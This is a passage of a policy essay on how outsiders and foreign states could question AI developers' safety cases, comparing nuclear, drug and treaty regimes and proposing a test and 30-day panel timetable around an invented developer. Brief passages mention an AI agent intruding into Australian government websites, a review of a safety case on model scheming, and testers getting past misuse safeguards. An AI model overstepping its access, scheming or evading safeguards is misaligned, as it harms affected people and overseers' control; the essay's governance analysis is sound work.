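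*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above a set threshold of computing power would need close oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

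This would suit Australia, which has an institute that could raise its concerns from inside the network. A state without one would need a member to speak for it. The network would in effect settle disputes through its power to pause, so its voting rule would matter. If a majority could order a pause, the United States and China might refuse to join, but if every member had to agree, the developer's home state could block any pause.

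*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Its assessors would examine whether a country's regulation met international standards. Other states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports of specialised hardware to those countries. The scheme borrows from aviation, where an international organisation audits how well governments supervise their airlines.

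Under certification, Australia would ask the organisation whether American law required developers to prevent agents from reaching live government websites, instead of asking OpenAI why its agent could reach one. The developer's secrets could stay with its own regulator, and finding a general weakness in the law is probably more useful than finding one company's mistake. But a well-designed regulator can still accept a bad safety case. Certification also depends on states being willing to restrict trade, and a threat from Australia alone would put little pressure on the United States.

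Two other proposals depend heavily on the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the two countries would cap the computing power used in training, monitor AI chips and restrict some research. It would ban the largest training runs, however good a developer's safety case. States would mostly question each other about cheating, and the draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice.

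*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines joint US and Chinese regulation with open research. Open research would help Australian scientists find a flaw in a safety argument. But with the US and China as regulators, Australia would have to persuade one of them to take up the flaw, and no outsider could easily overrule them if both chose to ignore it.

### Secrets, rivals and vetoes

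Questions from foreign states raise the same worries about leaks and competitors as questions from other outsiders, and states can have mixed motives. Australia's cybersecurity agencies want frontier companies to train locally partly so that the government can gain "access and influence" over leading AI systems. The agencies may sincerely want both safety and influence, but a developer could not tell which motive lay behind each question.

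Many useful questions can be answered without revealing secrets, though. Australia mainly needed to know what the agent had taken, when OpenAI found out, and whether the company could detect the next intrusion. OpenAI could answer all of these without describing how it trains its models. For more sensitive questions, experts from an allied institute could examine the records and tell Australia only whether the answer was satisfactory. A state that distrusted the institute's government would find this less convincing.

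The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for letting states question each other and setting a deadline for replies. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded within days with questions of its own. The states that had asked did not think Russia had answered theirs, and a duty to answer is weak if no one can rule on whether the answer is adequate.

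The convention also has sensible safeguards against abuse. Members can demand a challenge inspection, but the governing council can stop it by a three-quarters majority if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspected state can also shield unrelated secrets. No member has ever requested such an inspection, which may mean that the threat of one deters violations, or that governments consider a request too hostile. An AI agreement would probably need a milder procedure that states were willing to use regularly.

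The fear of a veto is strongest when every question delays a release. If nearly 200 states could ask questions, a developer might never finish answering. But a right to an answer can have a time limit. For example, the ten-day deadline would fit inside the 30-day window for the American government's voluntary reviews. A single international contact point could also combine similar questions. States could have a right to answers without a veto, and the Espoo Convention doesn't give neighbours a veto either. The developer's home state would still make the final decision, though, and it may care less about a foreign health service than about its own industry.

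The best reason to accept these difficulties is that exposed states otherwise have very little say. Australians did not choose OpenAI's test or decide which safeguards it would lack, and they could not vote for the officials who supervise the company. Kwon recommended better protection of government websites. That would help against any intruder, but it does not answer the objection that Australia bore part of the risk of an experiment it had never heard of.

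### The United States and China

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and the next exchange was due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

OpenAI failed to warn Australia quickly. An incident channel could let one government give the other a quick warning, but that warning would come after something had gone wrong. Neither announcement gave other countries a way to ask questions through the channel. Burnham's planned G20 talks in 2027 could bring in more countries, including Australia, but most states have no seat of their own in the G20.

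## How the regimes compare, and what would count as a reasonable question

Australia's committee could question OpenAI in public but had little power to make it answer. A comparison on the seven questions shows a similar weakness in most of the nine cases. Where a case involves several procedures, the table covers only one: the Sizewell B inquiry for Britain, petitions about generic drugs for the FDA, and the FRONTIER Act for the American bills.

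| Regime | Who may ask | About what | With which documents | In what form | Duty to answer | Who rules on disputes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC contested hearing | People with standing and a supported contention | The application, but not the NRC's rules | Application, disclosures, some secrets under protective order | Through judges; cross-examination by permission | Yes | Licensing board, then Commission | Board can refuse or add conditions |
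| Sizewell B inquiry | Any registered objector | Need, cost, safety, waste, local effects | Written evidence; safety case unfinished | Cross-examination | In person, at the hearing | Inspector | Advice to a minister |
| FDA petition | Anyone | A pending drug approval | Whatever the petitioner can find | Written | FDA must reply; company need not | FDA | Delays approval only to protect public health |
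| Espoo Convention | Affected states; their public can comment | Cross-border harm | Impact assessment, without protected secrets | Comments and talks between governments | Reasons, given with the decision | Nobody, except on whether harm is likely | "Due account" |
| Outside reviews of Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Invited reviewers, or readers of published reports | The company's safety argument | What the company shares | Written reviews and private exchanges | None | Nobody | Company may revise its report |
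| US release reviews | Federal officials | Mainly cyber capabilities | The model and private briefings | Tests and meetings | None in law | Unclear | Release or delay |
| EU AI Act | The Commission; others can complain | Compliance with the Act | Whatever the Commission needs | Written requests and model tests | Yes, with fines | Commission, then EU courts | Commission can restrict a model |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Evaluators the developer hires | Adequacy of safeguards | Unredacted records | Interviews and requests | Yes, with daily penalties | Federal officials | Suspension only for imminent catastrophe |
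| Australian committee | Members of Parliament | AI's effects on Australia | Company statements, government records | Live, in public | Weak for witnesses abroad | The committee | Advice to the government |

No regime gives outsiders a veto. Only the NRC's hearings and the Sizewell B inquiry let them get answers from the developer's witnesses, and the US and UK have since moved most of the questioning to judges or examiners. In the AI cases, only officials or evaluators can compel an answer, so everyone else has to persuade them to ask.

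The regimes also differ in whether someone independent decides if an answer is good enough. The NRC's boards do this, but nobody does under the Espoo Convention, which is partly why the argument over Belarus's reactor site dragged on. Most of the AI arrangements also lack an independent judge. If the developer, or an official who wants the matter closed, decides whether a reply is adequate, a vague one can easily satisfy the duty to answer.

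The older regimes generally exclude arguments about how safe is safe enough. The NRC sends them to its rule-making, and British examiners can refuse to hear challenges to national policy. This works because someone other than the developer has already set the standard in public. AI companies still mostly choose their own thresholds, so a hearing that excluded the subject would leave people nowhere to raise it.

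### What cross-examination can test

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether cross-examination is a good way to test scientific evidence. Barry Boyer, a US Justice Department lawyer, reviewed the dispute in *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings*, starting from a distinction drawn by Kenneth Culp Davis, a professor of administrative law. Davis thought trial methods suited facts about particular people and companies, such as who did what and why, while written submissions and argument suited general facts, such as how a chemical behaves.

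A safety case for an AI model involves both facts about the company, such as whether testers really spent 100 hours trying to misuse the model, and general questions, such as whether 100 hours of failed attempts is good evidence of what a determined criminal could do. A good questioner may need to ask about both, but live questioning helps much more in checking whether the testers spent the 100 hours.

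There are better arguments for cross-examination than that it catches liars. Its supporters described expert reports padded with salesmanship, and others so brief that they gave a conclusion with hardly any reasoning. Questioning brings out the conditions the expert left unstated. Some supporters thought it more useful for forecasts than for past events, because a forecast depends on more assumptions. Experts may also write more carefully if they know someone will question them.

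Boyer noted that cross-examination may also let an objector who can't afford a rival study expose a fault in the applicant's. Sometimes only one or two scientists have examined a site, and questioning them is the only way to build a record. Frontier AI has a similar problem, since the developer may be the only organisation that has tested the final model at length.

Critics complained about the cost and delay, and doubted that advocates were good at finding scientific errors. Some scientists also refuse to take part. Boyer cites a National Academy of Sciences memorandum saying that many people who reviewed drugs for the FDA would probably be unwilling to continue if they had to testify. This matters for AI because it has few independent experts, and the most knowledgeable may have other offers of work.

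Live questioning helps least with statistical judgements. In the aspartame dispute, much depended on how many untreated rats would normally develop brain tumours. A lawyer could have asked why Searle preferred one set of control data, but judging the answer meant comparing studies, counting tumours and deciding how much weight each study deserved. Scientists do that better with the data in front of them than in a witness box.

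Even specialists find this hard with AI tests. Two of the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* tried a formal method of weighing evidence, asking how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they could make little direct use of its outputs, and a barrister with one afternoon is unlikely to do better.

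Some numbers in safety cases look more scientific than they are. Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science" for questions that people can put in scientific language but scientists can't answer. Weinberg suggested that procedures borrowed from the law suit these questions best. A claim that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster is probably of this type, because nobody can run an experiment to test it. Cross-examination can make the developer explain which parts of the number came from measurements and which from guesses, though it can't produce a better number.

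Peter Schuck, a law professor at Yale, argued more broadly for adversarial methods. He said they give different interests a voice and a strong incentive to find facts and test other people's, and that the people affected are the most likely to know what information matters. This is a good argument for admitting the hospitals that would treat the victims of an attack, but it is less convincing for rival companies, whose incentive is to win. The peanut butter makers had a strong incentive to find facts, and they spent 20 weeks on them.

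A bias in the method itself may matter more. Boyer suggested that trial procedures are better at exposing a project's faults than at showing its merits. He concluded that their accuracy depends on the policy behind the decision. They fit a policy of holding back when the consequences are uncertain, but they will block too much if the policy is to let growth go ahead despite uncertainty. Fault-finding therefore suits safety cases, where a developer has to overcome a presumption that its system is unsafe, but not the separate decision about how much risk the model's benefits justify.

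Boyer borrowed the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's comparison of such decisions to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension on all the others. Allowing more biological risk to speed up medical research would affect patients, laboratories, insurers and other countries. Each possible limit would affect them differently, so questioning one company's witnesses can't settle which limit to choose.

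### How much procedure is enough

American law has a well-known method for deciding how much procedure is worth having. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, considered the case of a man whose disability benefits officials had stopped after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. George Eldridge said that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

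1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought a hearing would add little because these cases usually depended on routine medical reports by specialists who had examined the patient. It contrasted them with welfare cases, in which witnesses' honesty often matters and written submissions are a poor basis for a decision. It also noted that Eldridge would get full back payments if he won later, although a hearing and decision could take more than a year.

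The ruling gives outsiders no constitutional right to question an AI developer. But a legislature could use the three factors as a checklist, and they give quite different results for a frontier model. Back payments cannot compensate people who die in an epidemic. The developer has an interest in prompt release, but a month's delay usually loses it revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, and those losses are easier to recover from.

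The risk of error also looks higher than in Eldridge's case, because a safety case is not a routine report and the people who write it work for the company seeking approval. Anthropic's staff survey, in which five employees changed their answers after the company followed up, raised the kind of doubt that written answers don't resolve well. But Powell stressed that procedures should fit typical cases, not the rare exceptions. Most questions about a safety case concern missing facts or unexplained assumptions, so written questions are a sensible default, with live questioning for disputes about what someone knew or did.

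Hearings cost money, but probably not enough to rule them out. The NRC estimated that its March 2026 proposal to shorten and simplify hearings would save the public, industry and government a combined $51.7 million over five years. The agency dropped some of those changes in the final rule, so the saving may be smaller. It also said that relying mainly on written statements keeps the record clear and precise. Delay is a bigger worry for AI, because a model can become out of date in less time than a reactor hearing takes.

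### A test for a reasonable question

The nine cases suggest a test for deciding which questions a developer should have to answer. The version here is an illustration, and no authority has adopted it. A question is reasonable if it meets four conditions:

1. It concerns a step in the safety case that could change the decision.
2. The questioner gives a ground for doubting that step.
3. The developer has not already answered it.
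4. The developer can answer it without dangerous disclosure.

The first condition resembles the NRC's requirement that a contention be material. A "step" has to include the developer's unstated claim that it has considered every important route to harm. Otherwise a company could escape questions about a danger by leaving it out of its safety case. For this reason, the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case worked out its own list of routes to harm. It also asked whether harm could occur without the abilities the company was testing for.

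The grounds for doubt can be modest. The NRC requires facts or expert opinion, which is fair when the application is mostly public. But a campaign group that has seen only a redacted AI safety case can't be expected to offer expert opinion on the missing pages. A comparable accident, a published test on a similar model or a contradiction between two of the company's documents should be enough. For example, CrowdStrike's faulty update would be enough to ask Google which controls would stop a harmful change.

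To count, an answer must address the doubt behind the question. Anthropic corrected one of its answers to METR only after a second question, so a questioner needs at least one follow-up question. Anyone who rejects an answer should also have to say what a sufficient answer would be. Belarus complained, with some justification, that nobody had told it exactly what was missing from its assessment.

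The last condition is the easiest for a developer to abuse, because almost any detail about safeguards might help an attacker a little. Material should count as dangerous if it would help someone cause serious harm, not just because it would embarrass the company or interest a competitor. Developers can disclose commercial secrets to named experts under a protective order. When a full answer would be dangerous, the presiding officer should first look for a safer version of the question.

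The test does not depend on the questioner's motive. As at the FDA, a rival with a valid point should get an answer even if it also wants delay. Questioners should still have to disclose who paid for the question, because that helps the presiding officer judge how much to trust the facts behind it.

The test has a weakness that is hard to remove. Ten doubts may each be too minor to change a decision but together make the safety case unconvincing, and a presiding officer who considers them one at a time will refuse all ten. Letting questioners combine related doubts would help, but would make their questions longer.

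### Four questions about an invented safety case

Suppose a developer called Calder wants to release a model that could give expert help with dangerous pathogens if its safeguards failed. Calder and its safety case are invented. Its argument has the same general shape as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sketches how a developer could show that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Calder makes three claims:

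- Thirty specialists each spent 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and only two succeeded.
- Most people who wanted to make a pathogen would give up sooner than that.
- If someone found a new way past the safeguards, Calder would notice and fix it within a month, before the risk exceeded the limit.

A biosecurity charity asks whether the specialists tested the model while it was connected to other software. Calder's testers used an ordinary chat window, but its customers will be able to connect the model to biological databases and laboratory equipment. The charity bases its doubt on a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reports that connecting a model to such tools can increase its biological capabilities and may allow assistance that the developer has restricted in the model itself. The presiding officer should admit this question. If the tools make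 the safeguards easier to defeat, the 100 hours of testing are weak evidence of how safe the product Calder will sell is. Calder can disclose whether it ran such tests, for how long and with what success rate, without explaining how anyone got past the safeguards.

A hospital association asks why Calder thinks it can fix a new weakness within a month. Calder appears to have copied the figure, without giving evidence for it, from the 2025 example, where one month is an "arbitrary stand-in" for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. This question is also reasonable, and Calder could answer it by giving the dates on which it discovered and fixed its last few weaknesses. If it has never had to fix one, it should admit that the month is a guess, and the authority can then decide whether to require a drill before release.

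A neighbouring country asks for the exact prompts that the two successful specialists used. Its concern is reasonable, since two failures out of thirty might matter a great deal, but publishing the prompts could help an attacker. The presiding officer should refuse the question as written and admit a narrower one. Calder would have to disclose how serious the two failures were and whether it has fixed them. Independent experts could see the prompts in a closed session and report whether the fixes work.

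A rival developer asks which biology papers Calder used to train the model. The presiding officer should refuse the question, because Calder relies on its safeguards and doesn't claim that the model lacks biological knowledge. The answer couldn't change the decision, though it might help the rival. If Calder had argued that it removed dangerous papers from the training data, the question would concern a step in the safety case. Its commercial sensitivity would then be a reason to hold a closed session rather than refuse the question.

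The rival would have succeeded if it had asked the charity's question about connected software. The charity would have failed if Calder had already published tests with that software and the charity had not read them.

### Who should rule on disputes

The regulator is the obvious candidate to apply the test because it already knows the application and can act quickly. But its staff may have spent months negotiating with the developer before outsiders see the result. Boyer described this at the Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1970s, where staff and applicants settled their differences before the public hearing. By then neither wanted to reopen the plan, and some objectors concluded that the hearing was a "stacked deck" and resorted to delay. A regulator that rules on questions about its own earlier work has a reason to find them unreasonable. Officials may also answer to a government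 that wants the model released, or one that has quarrelled with the developer.

An independent panel has less of its own work to defend. The NRC justified keeping its licensing boards by saying they are independent, have both legal and technical expertise, and can concentrate on hearings. The FDA's aspartame board is a less encouraging example because it started years late and the commissioner then overruled it on tumours.

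Experts can also present value judgements as science. According to Boyer, the head of one panel reviewing drugs for the FDA complained that vague categories led different panels to inconsistent results, and that members hadn't understood the legal consequences of their ratings. A panel on AI safety cases would need a precise task, such as deciding whether a question meets the four conditions and whether the answer deals with it. It would also need members who don't depend on AI companies for work, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

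A court is even more independent and can punish a witness who lies, but judges rarely have the technical knowledge to decide whether a test was good enough. Courts are also slow and usually see the dispute after the authority has decided. In the United States, *Vermont Yankee* prevents judges from adding procedures that neither Congress nor the agency chose. A court could still usefully decide whether a panel broke its own rules by refusing a question.

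Affected states may not trust any of these bodies if the developer's home government appoints them. A joint body like the Espoo inquiry commission, to which each side appoints an expert, would be fairer to them. But that commission can take up to four months and can't stop a project. A larger body of states might fail to agree, as the Espoo parties did in 2017, and governments would hesitate to give foreign members access to the details of a model's safeguards.

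An independent panel is probably the best choice for most questions, with a court available to review refusals. For a question from another state, the panel could add a member whom that state nominates and the home government clears. This wouldn't satisfy a state whose experts can't get clearance, and China and the United States might well refuse to clear each other's experts.

### An illustrative 30-day timetable

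A panel could apply this test within 30 days, the same window the US government uses in its voluntary reviews. The timetable is invented, and its numbers are only starting points.

| Days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Calder files its full safety case with the panel and publishes a version without dangerous details |
| 1–7 | Outsiders submit questions, up to five each, with a page of reasons for each question |
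| 8–10 | The panel merges duplicates, admits up to 40 questions and gives a short reason for each refusal |
| 11–17 | Calder answers in writing, and a senior employee signs the answers |
| 18–19 | Each questioner may send one follow-up per answer |
| 20–22 | Calder answers the follow-ups |
| 23–25 | The panel holds closed sessions on sensitive material and live questioning on up to three disputes about credibility |
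| 26–28 | The panel reports which steps in the safety case it finds supported and which remain in doubt |
| 29–30 | The authority approves, refuses or sets conditions |

The authority could still approve the model if the panel had reported a doubt, but it would have to explain its decision in writing. This gives the questioners some influence but no veto. A court could later compare the explanation with the panel's report.

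The limits on questions would do most to prevent delay. Boyer reported that electricity companies thought objectors threatened long hearings to get expensive additions, such as cooling towers, that they couldn't have won on the merits. A questioner can't make that threat if the number of questions and the final day are both fixed. Companies might set up several groups to get around the limit of five, which is another reason to require questioners to disclose who funds them.

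Penalties should be for misconduct, not for losing, because people will not ask difficult questions if a wrong guess could ruin them. A company that questions a rival might pay a deposit of $50,000, and lose it if the panel finds that the company invented its grounds or repeated questions the panel had refused. A resident who did the same would lose the right to ask more questions, but no money. If Calder gave an evasive answer, the clock would stop until it gave a proper one, and it would pay the costs of the extra round. Another week of waiting would matter more than a small fine to a developer with a billion-dollar product. Anyone who leaked material from a closed session would face exclusion and a serious penalty.

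The panel would need enough people to understand the safety case. The team that examined Google DeepMind's document spent about four person-months on it, so doing the same work in 30 days would take about four full-time reviewers. If five large developers each released four important models a year, the reviews would take 80 person-months, or about seven full-time reviewers, which is affordable. But this estimate comes from one review of one type of risk, and biological misuse would need different specialists. The team also had to write its own system description and definition of severe harm. Calder would have to supply both, so the panel might need somewhat less time. However, the team worked almost entirely from public documents, and checking the company's records would take longer.

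The early deadlines are harder to meet than the total suggests. Six people working one day a week for three months put in about 78 days of work. The panel has to rule on questions by day 10, which leaves about seven or eight working days, so it would need around ten full-time reviewers to do the same analysis. If it ruled after a quicker reading, it would probably refuse some good questions. Outsiders would have only a week to read the safety case, which hurts volunteers much more than rival companies.

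Both problems would ease if Calder filed a nearly final safety case two weeks earlier, though the process would then take 44 days. Calder would also have to stop changing the model sooner, or explain every change. The NRC's March proposal allowed time for two successive hearings, one on the original contentions and another on information that came up later. Thirty days is too short for both. If Calder added a new tool on day 20, the panel could restart the clock only for the steps of the safety case that the tool affects.
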